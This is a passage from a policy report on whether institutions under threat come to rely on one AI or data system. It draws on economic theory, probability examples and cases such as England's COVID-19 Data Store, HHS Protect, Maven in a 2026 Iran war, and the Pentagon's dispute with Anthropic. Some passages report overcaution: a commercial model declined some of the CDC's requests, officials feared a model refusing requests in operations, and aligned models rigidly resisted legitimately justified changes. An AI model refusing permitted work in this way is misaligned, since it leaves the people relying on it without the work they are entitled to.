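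*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) offers a theory of how AI could centralize organizations. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can gather what people on the spot know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens that argument by turning local know-how into data that headquarters can own, and by letting headquarters process more of it.

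In their model, headquarters oversees *N* local units but can process information from only *K* of them. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a local manager's efforts by *λ*, and *α* is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Centralizing is sure to be more efficient if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With five units and an *α* of 0.2, a *λ* above 3.25 is enough to make centralizing worthwhile if headquarters can handle two units. If AI lets headquarters handle all five, a *λ* above 1.3 is enough. Centralizing can also be worthwhile below these levels, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

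The model is about who should own a firm's assets, and it doesn't include a threat. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect that local decisions may have the advantage in turbulent periods, when people need to react quickly to local information. This agrees with the finding that decentralized firms did better in the recession of 2008–09. So the theory predicts more centralization in the long run but allows for an exception in the conditions this report is about. The early evidence they cite is mostly about older technology. In the 1980s, for example, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each store when to bake and when to hand out free samples.

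Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that headquarters also has hard-won knowledge, such as marketing skills, and that AI could pass it to the branches. A regional food inspector might then do an analysis that once required the agency's statisticians.

Other theoretical work doesn't settle whether a threatened institution would rely on one AI system. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) describes how a firm could entrench central control by training its staff mainly to carry out a central system's decisions. *Strategic Automation and Decision-Making Authority*, by Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, presents a model in which centralized firms may automate the divisions that face the most risk and uncertainty, while decentralized firms do the opposite. That model is about automating production, so it applies only loosely to advice.

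There is less empirical evidence, and some of it points the other way. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found that firms became more decentralized after adopting software for organizing shared work, and hired fewer managers per employee than other firms. But this software isn't AI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that companies using AI to flatten their hierarchies were still far from the mainstream. Whether AI centralizes firms is therefore still mostly a theoretical question.

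### Asking for more information from fewer sources

The professionals in Whyte's simulations asked for more intelligence, which seems to contradict the claim that overloaded leaders cut their sources. Another of Whyte's experiments had a similar result, although AI was the threat in it rather than the adviser. According to the VCU Wilder School, almost 700 emergency and security professionals from four countries dealt with simulated foreign interference in an election. Those who believed an AI program was directing the attack doubted their training and asked for more information than those facing human hackers, whether or not the hackers had help from AI.

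An organization can ask for more information while using fewer sources. The food agency's director could put ten questions to the AI system in the time it takes to reach one regional office by phone. She would be asking for more information than usual but getting nearly all of it from one source. Experimenters who count only requests can't distinguish this from a wider search.

Leaders could also narrow their sources to a few trusted people, as Driskell and Salas suggested the leader of a larger group might do. Many would probably prefer this. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary of a meta-analysis, reports that people who have to act on advice generally prefer to get it from a human. Those studies were about consumers, who may have more time to talk to an adviser than an official in a crisis does.

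But trusted people are overloaded too. If the director's three closest aides all read the AI system's summary before they brief her, their briefings share one source, though she may believe she has hardly used the system.

### What the system reads and what leaders read

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, lists four reasons that AI appeals to managers: it can sort incoming cases, propose options, condense long material and help managers test their ideas. Emergency managers seem to want similar help. Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026) describes them as optimistic but also skeptical about AI, and lists synthesizing information for decisions among its promising uses.

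This suggests that AI might broaden the information an organization considers. Unlike the water company's overloaded staff, an AI system can read every report and doesn't have to discard those that look like mistakes.

This is a good objection, but the director reads only the system's summary, not the reports themselves. Suppose 54 of the food agency's 60 reports point to spinach and six point to cheese. A ten-line summary might give cheese one line or leave it out. The agency would then be using more sources than ever, while its leaders received simpler messages through a single channel. The system also can't pass on what nobody has reported. If Nokia's middle managers had entered their false deadlines into a database, even a perfect summary would have repeated them.

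The director can ask the system which reports don't fit the spinach theory and may get an answer in seconds, so AI makes it much easier to look for contrary evidence. But it widens her information only if she still asks such questions under threat, when people tend to rely on what they already expect.

The system might also fail to relieve the person relying on it. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a conceptual paper on infrastructure such as power grids, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn that a stream of automated alerts can overwhelm operators. They also argue that people should set the goals and limits because AI struggles with crises unlike those in its training data. This concern about unfamiliar crises applies more to a system trained on one network's past faults than to a general-purpose model that can reason about a new situation. Alert overload is partly a design problem, which a system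 could reduce by sending a short daily summary instead of an alarm every two minutes.

### Routine use and a good record

AI is already common in organizations, at least in minor roles. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of organizations regularly used AI in at least one function, though most firms were still running pilots. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis) reports that just over 40% of senior leaders in a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees used AI frequently by early 2026, compared with just over 20% of employees without managerial duties.

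This supports the argument, because the people who take control in a crisis are the ones most likely to know the tool. But they may have practiced with it only on other decisions, as with the lock maker's forecasting program.

A threatened institution may therefore return to methods it used before AI. A director with thirty years in food safety will probably respond to an outbreak by calling the five regional heads. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that officials rarely use AI openly in decisions about interconnected shocks, partly because time pressure and unreliable information make AI hard to trust.

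People under stress can also reject a machine that is right. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

This objection is strong today but will probably weaken with each year of routine use. Eventually the agency's director will have learned the job with an AI system, and may find calling the regional heads unfamiliar. The regional heads may also know less by then. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that reliance on AI can erode an institution's expertise and make delegation hard to reverse, but its survey experiment in Britain measured public attitudes to this risk, not the loss of expertise.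 *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a theoretical paper, reaches a related conclusion using a model in which AI recommendations replace the human effort that also builds shared knowledge.

Routine use matters less if people think the system performs badly, just as incompetent experts had less influence in the teams Xue studied. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors by following automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good record would therefore make the food agency's staff less likely to notice the system's next mistake.

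Training may reduce this effect. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a target, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately than 702 members of the public in nine countries. But the cadets were taking an online survey, with a median time of 12 minutes, so the result may not hold for officers under fire.

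The effect of pressure is uncertain. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people used an AI adviser to help them judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers added pressure through bonuses, pay deductions and a time limit. Pressure made people better or worse at knowing when to follow the advice, depending on the conditions. The threat was also very mild, since participants stood to lose part of a small payment.

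*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026), a trial that ended in November, examines how earlier AI advice affects people's later judgement in short management cases. The trial is relevant to whether routine use of AI forms a habit, but not to how a threat would affect that habit.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from a 1997 article by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) explains that real authority depends on who has the information and the practical ability to shape the decision. Park applies this to AI, arguing that a system that selects the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority even if a manager still signs every decision.

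Counting signatures doesn't show how much real authority the system has. Suppose the food agency's director accepts 98 of the system's 100 recommendations. If she would have made the same decision anyway in 80 cases, then she gave way in 18 of the other 20, and the system has a great deal of real authority. To find this out, a researcher would need to record her opinion before she saw each recommendation, as Kahn and colleagues did with the cadets.

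A leader who has just taken control may refuse to share it with other people or an AI system. According to Buteau's summary, a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning studied 199 startup founders and found that their use of AI depended as much on their willingness to delegate as on their beliefs about what AI could do.

Managers can also see AI as a threat to people's jobs. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed 2,000 American and British managers a video about AI's effect on productivity, the jobs it might displace, or an unrelated topic. The video about lost jobs reduced their intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average manager who saw it was less willing to adopt or promote AI than about two-thirds of those who saw the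 unrelated video. But AI caused the threat in that experiment, whereas the food agency's director may see AI as a way to escape a threat.

A director who wants to keep control in a crisis may still consult an AI system, because doing so may not feel like sharing control. A deputy who gives good advice may become a rival for her job, but the AI system won't. She can also ignore its advice without offending anyone. Some managers already let AI do more than advise them. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* cites a 2025 survey of more than 1,300 American managers, in which one in five of those who used AI to assess their staff let it make final decisions without human review. Those decisions were about other people's careers, though, and the managers might have been more careful with their own.

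Authority may also pass to the people who run the system. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that organizational rules can give a machine's outputs authority even though the machine doesn't hold authority as a person does. If the agency requires the director to explain in writing why she rejected a recommendation, but not why she accepted one, the system becomes harder to overrule, and the analyst who decides what it reads gains power.

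The company that supplies the system also has some control. Park compared an open model before and after alignment training, in which developers steer a model toward values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave legitimate reasons to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid.

Suppose the food agency's system, asked in neutral terms, recommends waiting for laboratory confirmation with probability *p*. In Park's model, its behavior would have to move by at least −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) before it favored an immediate recall. This minimum is 0.51 when *p* is 0.90 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99. If the supplier's training limits the movement to 1, the director may be able to change the recommendation by rewording the question when *p* is 0.90, but no wording would change it when *p* is 0.99.

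Waiting may be the right advice, but if it isn't, the agency would be repeating its supplier's well-learned response instead of its own. Park tested models rather than managers, so the results show what advice a director could get but not whether she would follow it.

### Five advisers and one system

Suppose the director asks five advisers whether spinach caused the outbreak. They work independently, and each is right 80% of the time. The chance that at least three are right is

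10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942.

So the majority is right about 94% of the time. If the five regional offices instead all ask one AI system that is right 90% of the time, they use a better source than any single adviser, but they are all wrong together in 10% of cases.

A system that was right 95% of the time would be more accurate than the advisers' majority, but its mistakes would be harder to notice. All five advisers are wrong together only about once in 3,000 cases, so when the majority is wrong, somebody nearly always objects. The director can also use the size of the majority to judge how far to trust it. A majority of four to one is right 98% of the time, but a majority of three to two is right only 80% of the time. Five offices that repeat one system's answer always agree, and the director may mistake their agreement for confirmation.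 Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, include groupthink among the things that AI would affect. A system that reported its own uncertainty accurately would restore some of the warning that disagreement among advisers provides.

Real advisers aren't independent, since they may have trained together or read the same laboratory report. Suppose that in a share *c* of cases they all rely on one source and give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. In the other cases they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.942 − 0.142*c*. When *c* is 0.3, this is 90%, no better than the AI system, although all five are wrong in only 6% of cases. When *c* is 0.5, all five are wrong in about 10% of cases, as often as the offices that share the system. If the advisers start reading the system's summary every morning,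 *c* could rise to 0.5 without anyone deciding to rely on AI.

The offices can also challenge the system's answer. If each of the five offices independently has a 20% chance of catching a mistake and speaking up, the chance that none does is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Mistakes then go unchallenged in 3.3% of all cases instead of 10%. If threat makes the staff more deferential and each office's chance falls to 5%, the figure rises to 7.7%. This assumes, generously, that the offices never reject a correct answer.

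The director could also consult several AI systems. Goldfarb expects competition between models to limit the power of any one developer, and asking a second system is quick and cheap. A majority of five independent systems, each right 90% of the time, would be right 99% of the time. If the five shared an answer in half of all cases, perhaps because they had similar training data, this would fall to 95%. That is still better than one system, though all five would be wrong together in 5% of cases.

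*AI as executive advisor* (Engelland, 2026), a company article, suggests using a panel of disagreeing AI personas, because executives can too easily ignore a single answer or use it to justify what they already want. The personas could raise objections that an executive hadn't considered. But if they all run on one model, they will probably share many of its mistakes.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, give a theoretical reason to expect one system to dominate. In their model, work goes to whichever person or machine offers the best quality for its cost and fits best with existing procedures. Because use improves the fit, the leader keeps attracting more work. They add that human oversight tends to become a formality as this happens. But if past use improves the fit only a little, two systems could share the work indefinitely.

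During an outbreak, the difficulty of adding a second system may matter more. The agency may have connected only one to its confidential hospital records, and connecting another could take weeks of legal and technical work.

### Rival predictions

The objections lead to different predictions about what a threatened institution will do. Four conditions should affect which one comes true:

| Condition | Favors reliance on one AI system | Favors another response |
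|---|---|---|
| Use before the crisis | Those now in charge have often used it for this kind of decision | They have used it for other work, so they return to phone calls and meetings |
| Perceived competence | It has a long, accurate record and no human expert seems better | It has recently made a visible mistake, or a respected expert disagrees with it |
| Control of the system | The leader's own staff run it | A rival office or a distrusted supplier runs it, so the leader keeps it at a distance |
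| Time available | Leaders have hours or a few days | With minutes they follow a drill, and with weeks they can consult other systems and experts |

Whether the institution used the system before the crisis probably matters most, because prior use affects the other conditions. People learn from experience whether a system is competent, and a system they already know saves them time. An agency that buys its first AI system during an outbreak may, like Gilbert's newspapers, spend generously but keep working as before.

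Belief in a system's competence can also come from general ideas about technology. In Whyte's election experiment, a small group of participants thought AI could eventually replace human expertise altogether. They took risks and acted against their training, while most of the others became cautious. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, treats such all-or-nothing views of technology as a danger in emergency management. An agency led by someone with these views might rely on a system with almost no track record.

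Conditions can also conflict. For example, the most accurate system may belong to the health ministry, which would like to take over the food agency. If the agency's director instead uses a worse system run by her own staff, control matters more to her than competence. If she secretly uses the ministry's system, researchers would need to check its logs, because she would probably not admit it in a survey.

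Researchers could test whether earlier use matters without creating a crisis. Suppose ten regional agencies adopt the same AI system at different times, and an outbreak then affects them all. If habit matters, agencies that had used the system for two years should consult it more during the outbreak, and call fewer people, than agencies that had used it for two months. If the longer-term users already called fewer people before the outbreak, the outbreak may not have caused that difference.

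## Real crises and the use of a single data or AI system

The food-safety agency is imaginary, but governments have used a single system to manage real emergencies. England's health service and the US health department each set one up for hospital data during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2026 the US military fought Iran with a targeting system that included an AI model. The two pandemic systems gathered and displayed information but did not make decisions. They are still relevant because they show which information channels leaders under threat close, what errors follow, and whether the old channels come back.

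### England's "single version of the truth"

When COVID-19 reached England, different parts of the National Health Service (NHS) were already collecting much of the data that its leaders needed, but nobody could see all of it together. NHS England's *The NHS COVID-19 Data Store* describes how the national bodies that run the service built a central store in March 2020, a job that would normally have taken years. The aim, according to NHS England's *Data integration*, was "a single version of the truth." The health secretary helped by issuing emergency notices that let organizations share patient data.

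The store drew on the existing sources instead of replacing them, so national leaders probably had more information than before, whereas the 1981 hypothesis predicts that they would have less. But the information now reached them through one channel, by design. Software from the American company Palantir connected the datasets. Its UK head, Louis Mosley, told HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, that groups with different versions of the truth might make contradictory or overlapping decisions.

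This is a good reason for a central store, though Mosley was describing his own company's product. Different versions can also be a sign that something is wrong. Suppose one office counts 40 free beds in a hospital, while another counts only those that have a nurse and gets 25. If the store shows only the figure of 40, planners may send 40 patients. If they saw both figures, they would probably ask about the gap.

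HSJ reported that the supporting information for every decision on matters such as vaccine supply could be traced back to the store. That suggests heavy use, though a manager could have made a decision by phone and looked up the figures afterward. Palantir managed its software on NHS England's instructions, according to NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store*. It did not control the store, but it built dashboards for NHS England's staff and for contractors from firms such as McKinsey.

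The NHS's arrangement with Palantir continued after the emergency that prompted it. Palantir's first agreement, in March 2020, led to an extension at £250,000 a month and then to a two-year contract for £23.5 million, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given ‘emergency’ Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021). The two-year contract cost almost £1 million a month, about four times the earlier rate, though it may have covered more work. Cori Crider, a lawyer who campaigned on the issue, had expected Palantir to keep the job because it had built the dashboards and was running them, according to Digital Health News' *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020). The uses of the store also grew, and openDemocracy's *300 reasons why US ‘spy-tech’ firm Palantir processes NHS data* counted 339 listed purposes for processing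 its information.

In November 2023, a consortium led by Palantir won the contract for a permanent successor, the NHS Federated Data Platform. NHS England's *Contract explainer* stresses that many people assessed the bids independently, and lists a seven-year term and exit planning among the safeguards against dependence on one supplier. Palantir had a head start of more than three years, though it may have won because its bid was the best. After seven more years, few managers may remember how they worked without its software.

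The case fits the prediction that a threatened institution will come to rely on one system, except that use before the crisis was supposed to matter most, and nobody had used this store before March 2020. The NHS's leaders could make up for the lack of practice by getting everyone to send data to the same place. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that NHS leaders were already talking with Palantir in 2019, and that an event that October included talks on a single record system for 65 million people. As at DuPont, the crisis seems to have sped up a change that some people already wanted.

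### Hospital reports that bypassed the CDC

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government closed an existing, working channel for hospital data. Nearly 40,000 health care facilities, including most American hospitals, regularly reported to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), an infection-tracking system run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Impact of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) on US Hospitals and Patients* describes how the CDC added daily questions about COVID-19 patients and hospital capacity in late March 2020.

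Two weeks later, the CDC's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), launched its own platform, HHS Protect. At first, hospitals could report to it in any of five ways, including through NHSN. On July 15, HHS removed NHSN as an option.

GAO's *HHS's Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021), an audit for Congress, gives the department's reasons: NHSN's data were incomplete, and the CDC was too slow to change its questions. The White House's coronavirus task force had given the CDC four days to add questions about supplies of the drug remdesivir. CDC officials said they needed longer, because federal law generally requires agencies to take steps such as seeking public comment before they collect information from more than ten people. HHS began asking hospitals about remdesivir on July 15 anyway, and didn't seek public comment on its hospital reporting requirements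 until September.

Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, played down the change. *Remarks on HHS Protect*, by Redfield and Jose Arrieta, the department's chief information officer, argues that the department had only streamlined collection, since hospital data ended up in HHS Protect whichever way they arrived. Senator Patty Murray had already objected in June that the alternative, a private company's system called TeleTracking, duplicated NHSN. Arrieta replied that TeleTracking was meant to cover hospitals that didn't report to the CDC, according to Healthcare IT News' *White House to hospitals*.

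Control moved up from a specialist agency to the department above it, as the 1981 model predicts. The model also predicts that organizations under threat rely on well-learned responses, which here would have meant continuing to use NHSN. Instead, the department switched to a system that was three months old.

### More hospitals reporting, less confidence in the data

The change went badly at first. Two weeks later, NPR (2020) quoted the co-founder of a tracking website complaining that the promised daily updates had never come, while hospitalizations were rising in 29 states. HHS had said that the CDC's system covered only 85% of hospitals and that the president's response required 100%. By July 30, 92% of hospitals had submitted data in the previous week.

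Hospital reporting kept improving. *Extrapolating Sentinel Surveillance Information to Estimate National COVID Hospital Admission Rates*, a peer-reviewed study, found that in the median state, more than 90% of hospitals reported COVID-19 admissions from September 2020 through 2023. According to GAO, at least 95% of hospitals in every state except Alaska and Colorado were reporting some capacity data by June 2021. The new system was not the only reason for the improvement, because from September 2020 hospitals had to report to keep receiving payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs. A similar rule might have improved reporting to NHSN just as much.

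A hospital that reports every day can also count the wrong things. HHS Protect began without a document defining its terms, and officials in one state told GAO that 80% of the questions they got from hospitals were about definitions, such as what counted as an intensive-care bed. Several groups that GAO interviewed trusted NHSN's data more than HHS Protect's. HHS replied that it checked for negative numbers, inconsistencies and other anomalies. It is hard to say who was right. *Multi-level quality assessment of United States COVID-19 epidemiological surveillance* notes that nobody had widely checked the quality of COVID-19 reporting across the state and national levels.

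Errors could matter a great deal, because HHS for a time gave each state a share of remdesivir equal to its share of hospitalized COVID-19 patients. Suppose a state has 500 of the country's 10,000 patients, so it gets 5% of the supply. If its hospitals count suspected cases generously and report 600 patients, its share rises to 600/10,100, or 5.9%, and every other state gets less. People chose this formula, but after that the reported numbers largely determined who got the drug.

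HHS was more careful with shortages. By June 2021, its data had flagged about 2,600 possible shortages of beds, staff or supplies. Federal teams checked these with the states, which resolved about 1,500 themselves. About 100 needed federal help, and the rest needed no action. Officials in one state warned that the data could show a shortage where none existed, because hospitals in the same group share supplies. If HHS had shipped supplies whenever the system flagged a shortage, most of the shipments would have been unnecessary.

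All three states that GAO interviewed also kept their own data channels and relied mainly on them. One received bed counts from its hospitals every ten minutes. The states' data also helped the federal government find an error. Members of the public noticed that HHS Protect's figures for one state differed sharply from the state's own, and HHS corrected them.

In December 2022, hospitals resumed sending their COVID-19 data to NHSN, the old channel. So this case only partly fits the prediction that organizations in a crisis will rely on one system. HHS had closed that channel and taken control of the data, but most people who had other sources kept using them.

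### Targeting with Maven in the Iran war

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that this was ten times as many as the military could have struck in that time before Maven. Maven, built by Palantir, puts intelligence from drones, satellites and many other sources on one map. Staff previously moved the same information by hand among eight or nine systems.

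In Maven, image-recognition models mark possible targets, and other software ranks the weapons that could hit them. A language model answers questions, suggests courses of action and looks for patterns in thousands of detections. When the war began, that model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude is one part of a much larger system.

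Like England's Data Store, US Central Command's version of Maven brought many sources into a single channel, 179 of them in 2024. But far fewer people handled the information. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000.

This could make errors harder to catch. Suppose each person in a cell has a 0.1% chance of noticing that a target is wrong and saying so. With 2,000 people, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 20 people, it is 2%. To match the larger cell, each of the 20 would need a chance of about 9.5%. That is quite possible if they actually look, because most of the 2,000 probably saw only fragments of the information, while someone using Maven can see all of it.

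The campaign is the closest documented case of officials using AI to decide in an emergency. A report on military AI by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, as saying that humans will always make the final decisions about what to shoot. That describes the officers' formal authority, but their real authority is harder to judge because, as with the food agency's director, it depends on what they would have chosen without the system. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but seven officers on duty at all times could have given each target ten minutes, and planners may have approved many targets before the war.

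On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish that AI selected the school, since people working from outdated intelligence could make the same mistake.

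CSET also studied how the military supplies ammunition and plans air missions, and found that much of the data a system like Maven would need existed only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

The military's use of Maven fits the prediction that institutions turn to tools they have practiced with. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and CSIS calculates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later. The military's use of Maven is weaker evidence that threat increases reliance on such tools, because the United States chose when to start the campaign and commanders might have used Maven just as much in a large exercise.

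### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon relied on a single language model because few models can run on its classified networks and it was slow to add others, not out of fear. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put a model on those networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later described the Pentagon as "single-threaded on one vendor," according to CSIS.

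Senior officials seem to have grasped this only in January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a sign that the supplier might object. According to Fortune (2026), he feared that the software might go down or refuse a request in the next such operation and leave American forces at risk. He called this a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leadership.

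The department and Anthropic were already negotiating. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a risk to the military's supply chain.

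Whether this was a response to a real threat is disputed. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security instead. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

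A federal appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, upheld a parallel designation in September by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

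There was little reason to fear a remote shutdown but some reason to fear that the model would refuse a request. In 2025, the CDC was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which declined some of its requests until the company fixed the problem. A supplier can also train the next version differently. The department tests each version before using it, but the tests may not include a request that turns out to be important in the next war.

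### Dependence on one system, or refusal to depend

The Pentagon depended on Claude, so it did not stop using it at once. In February, before the ban, an official told Axios that any break would need "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The president allowed six months for the change, so the military went to war using a model that its own leaders called a security risk. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the products in use in Iran.

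Part of the delay came from security reviews. Scientific American points to another problem with switching models. Each model fails in its own way, and people who have used one for months have learned where it goes wrong. A new model's mistakes may surprise them more often at first, even if it is better on average.

But the dependence lasted only months. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September, and that the work in Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the best model changes so often.

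The Pentagon had come to depend on one model through routine use and slow procurement. When its leaders noticed, they refused to keep depending on a supplier they didn't control. This fits the prediction that leaders keep a distrusted supplier's system at a distance, though here it took them half a year. It counts against the simple version of the argument, in which a threat pushes an institution toward its one trusted system, because the danger of losing that system pushed the Pentagon toward using several.

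How its leaders made the decision looks more like threat rigidity. Two men announced it on social media within about an hour of each other. The department's four-page written justification came three days later, and the record doesn't show what milder measures anyone considered. Stress might explain this, but so might anger or a wish to make an example of the company, which is how the California judge read it.

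Even with several models available, every officer may still get advice from only one if each command picks the model that suits it. Michael said that users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster, and that each suited different missions. The officers would also still be using the same platform, because the Pentagon has made the language model easy to replace but not the system around it. It made Maven a permanent program in March, and Palantir, which also supplied software for England's Data Store and HHS Protect, remains the main contractor.

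### What users did when a system vanished

Civilian agencies had to give up Claude much faster than the military. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives." The nuclear security agency ordered teams to pause work that used Claude. One contractor switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the orders after four weeks.

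These agencies could switch Claude off quickly, which suggests that most of them had not built their work around it. But trade associations for government contractors told the court that the ban had thrown workflows into disarray, and some of their members had embedded Claude's work in their products. An agency that looks for its dependencies only after losing a system probably didn't know how much it relied on that system. The court record also shows what agencies ordered more clearly than what their staff did next. An analyst without Claude might have called a colleague, opened another chatbot or left the work undone.

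A second withdrawal could help answer this. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The 19 days were long enough for people to change how they worked, but users didn't lose AI altogether, because they could turn to an older model or a competitor's.

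A researcher could learn whether an institution depended on the models by comparing its AI use, phone calls and meetings before, during and after those 19 days. If its staff switched to another model, they depended on AI but not on one system. If they called more people in June and kept doing so in July, they had probably been using AI in place of colleagues they could still reach. The comparison would be most useful for an institution that was also dealing with an emergency, since one without an emergency could wait three weeks for its preferred model to return.
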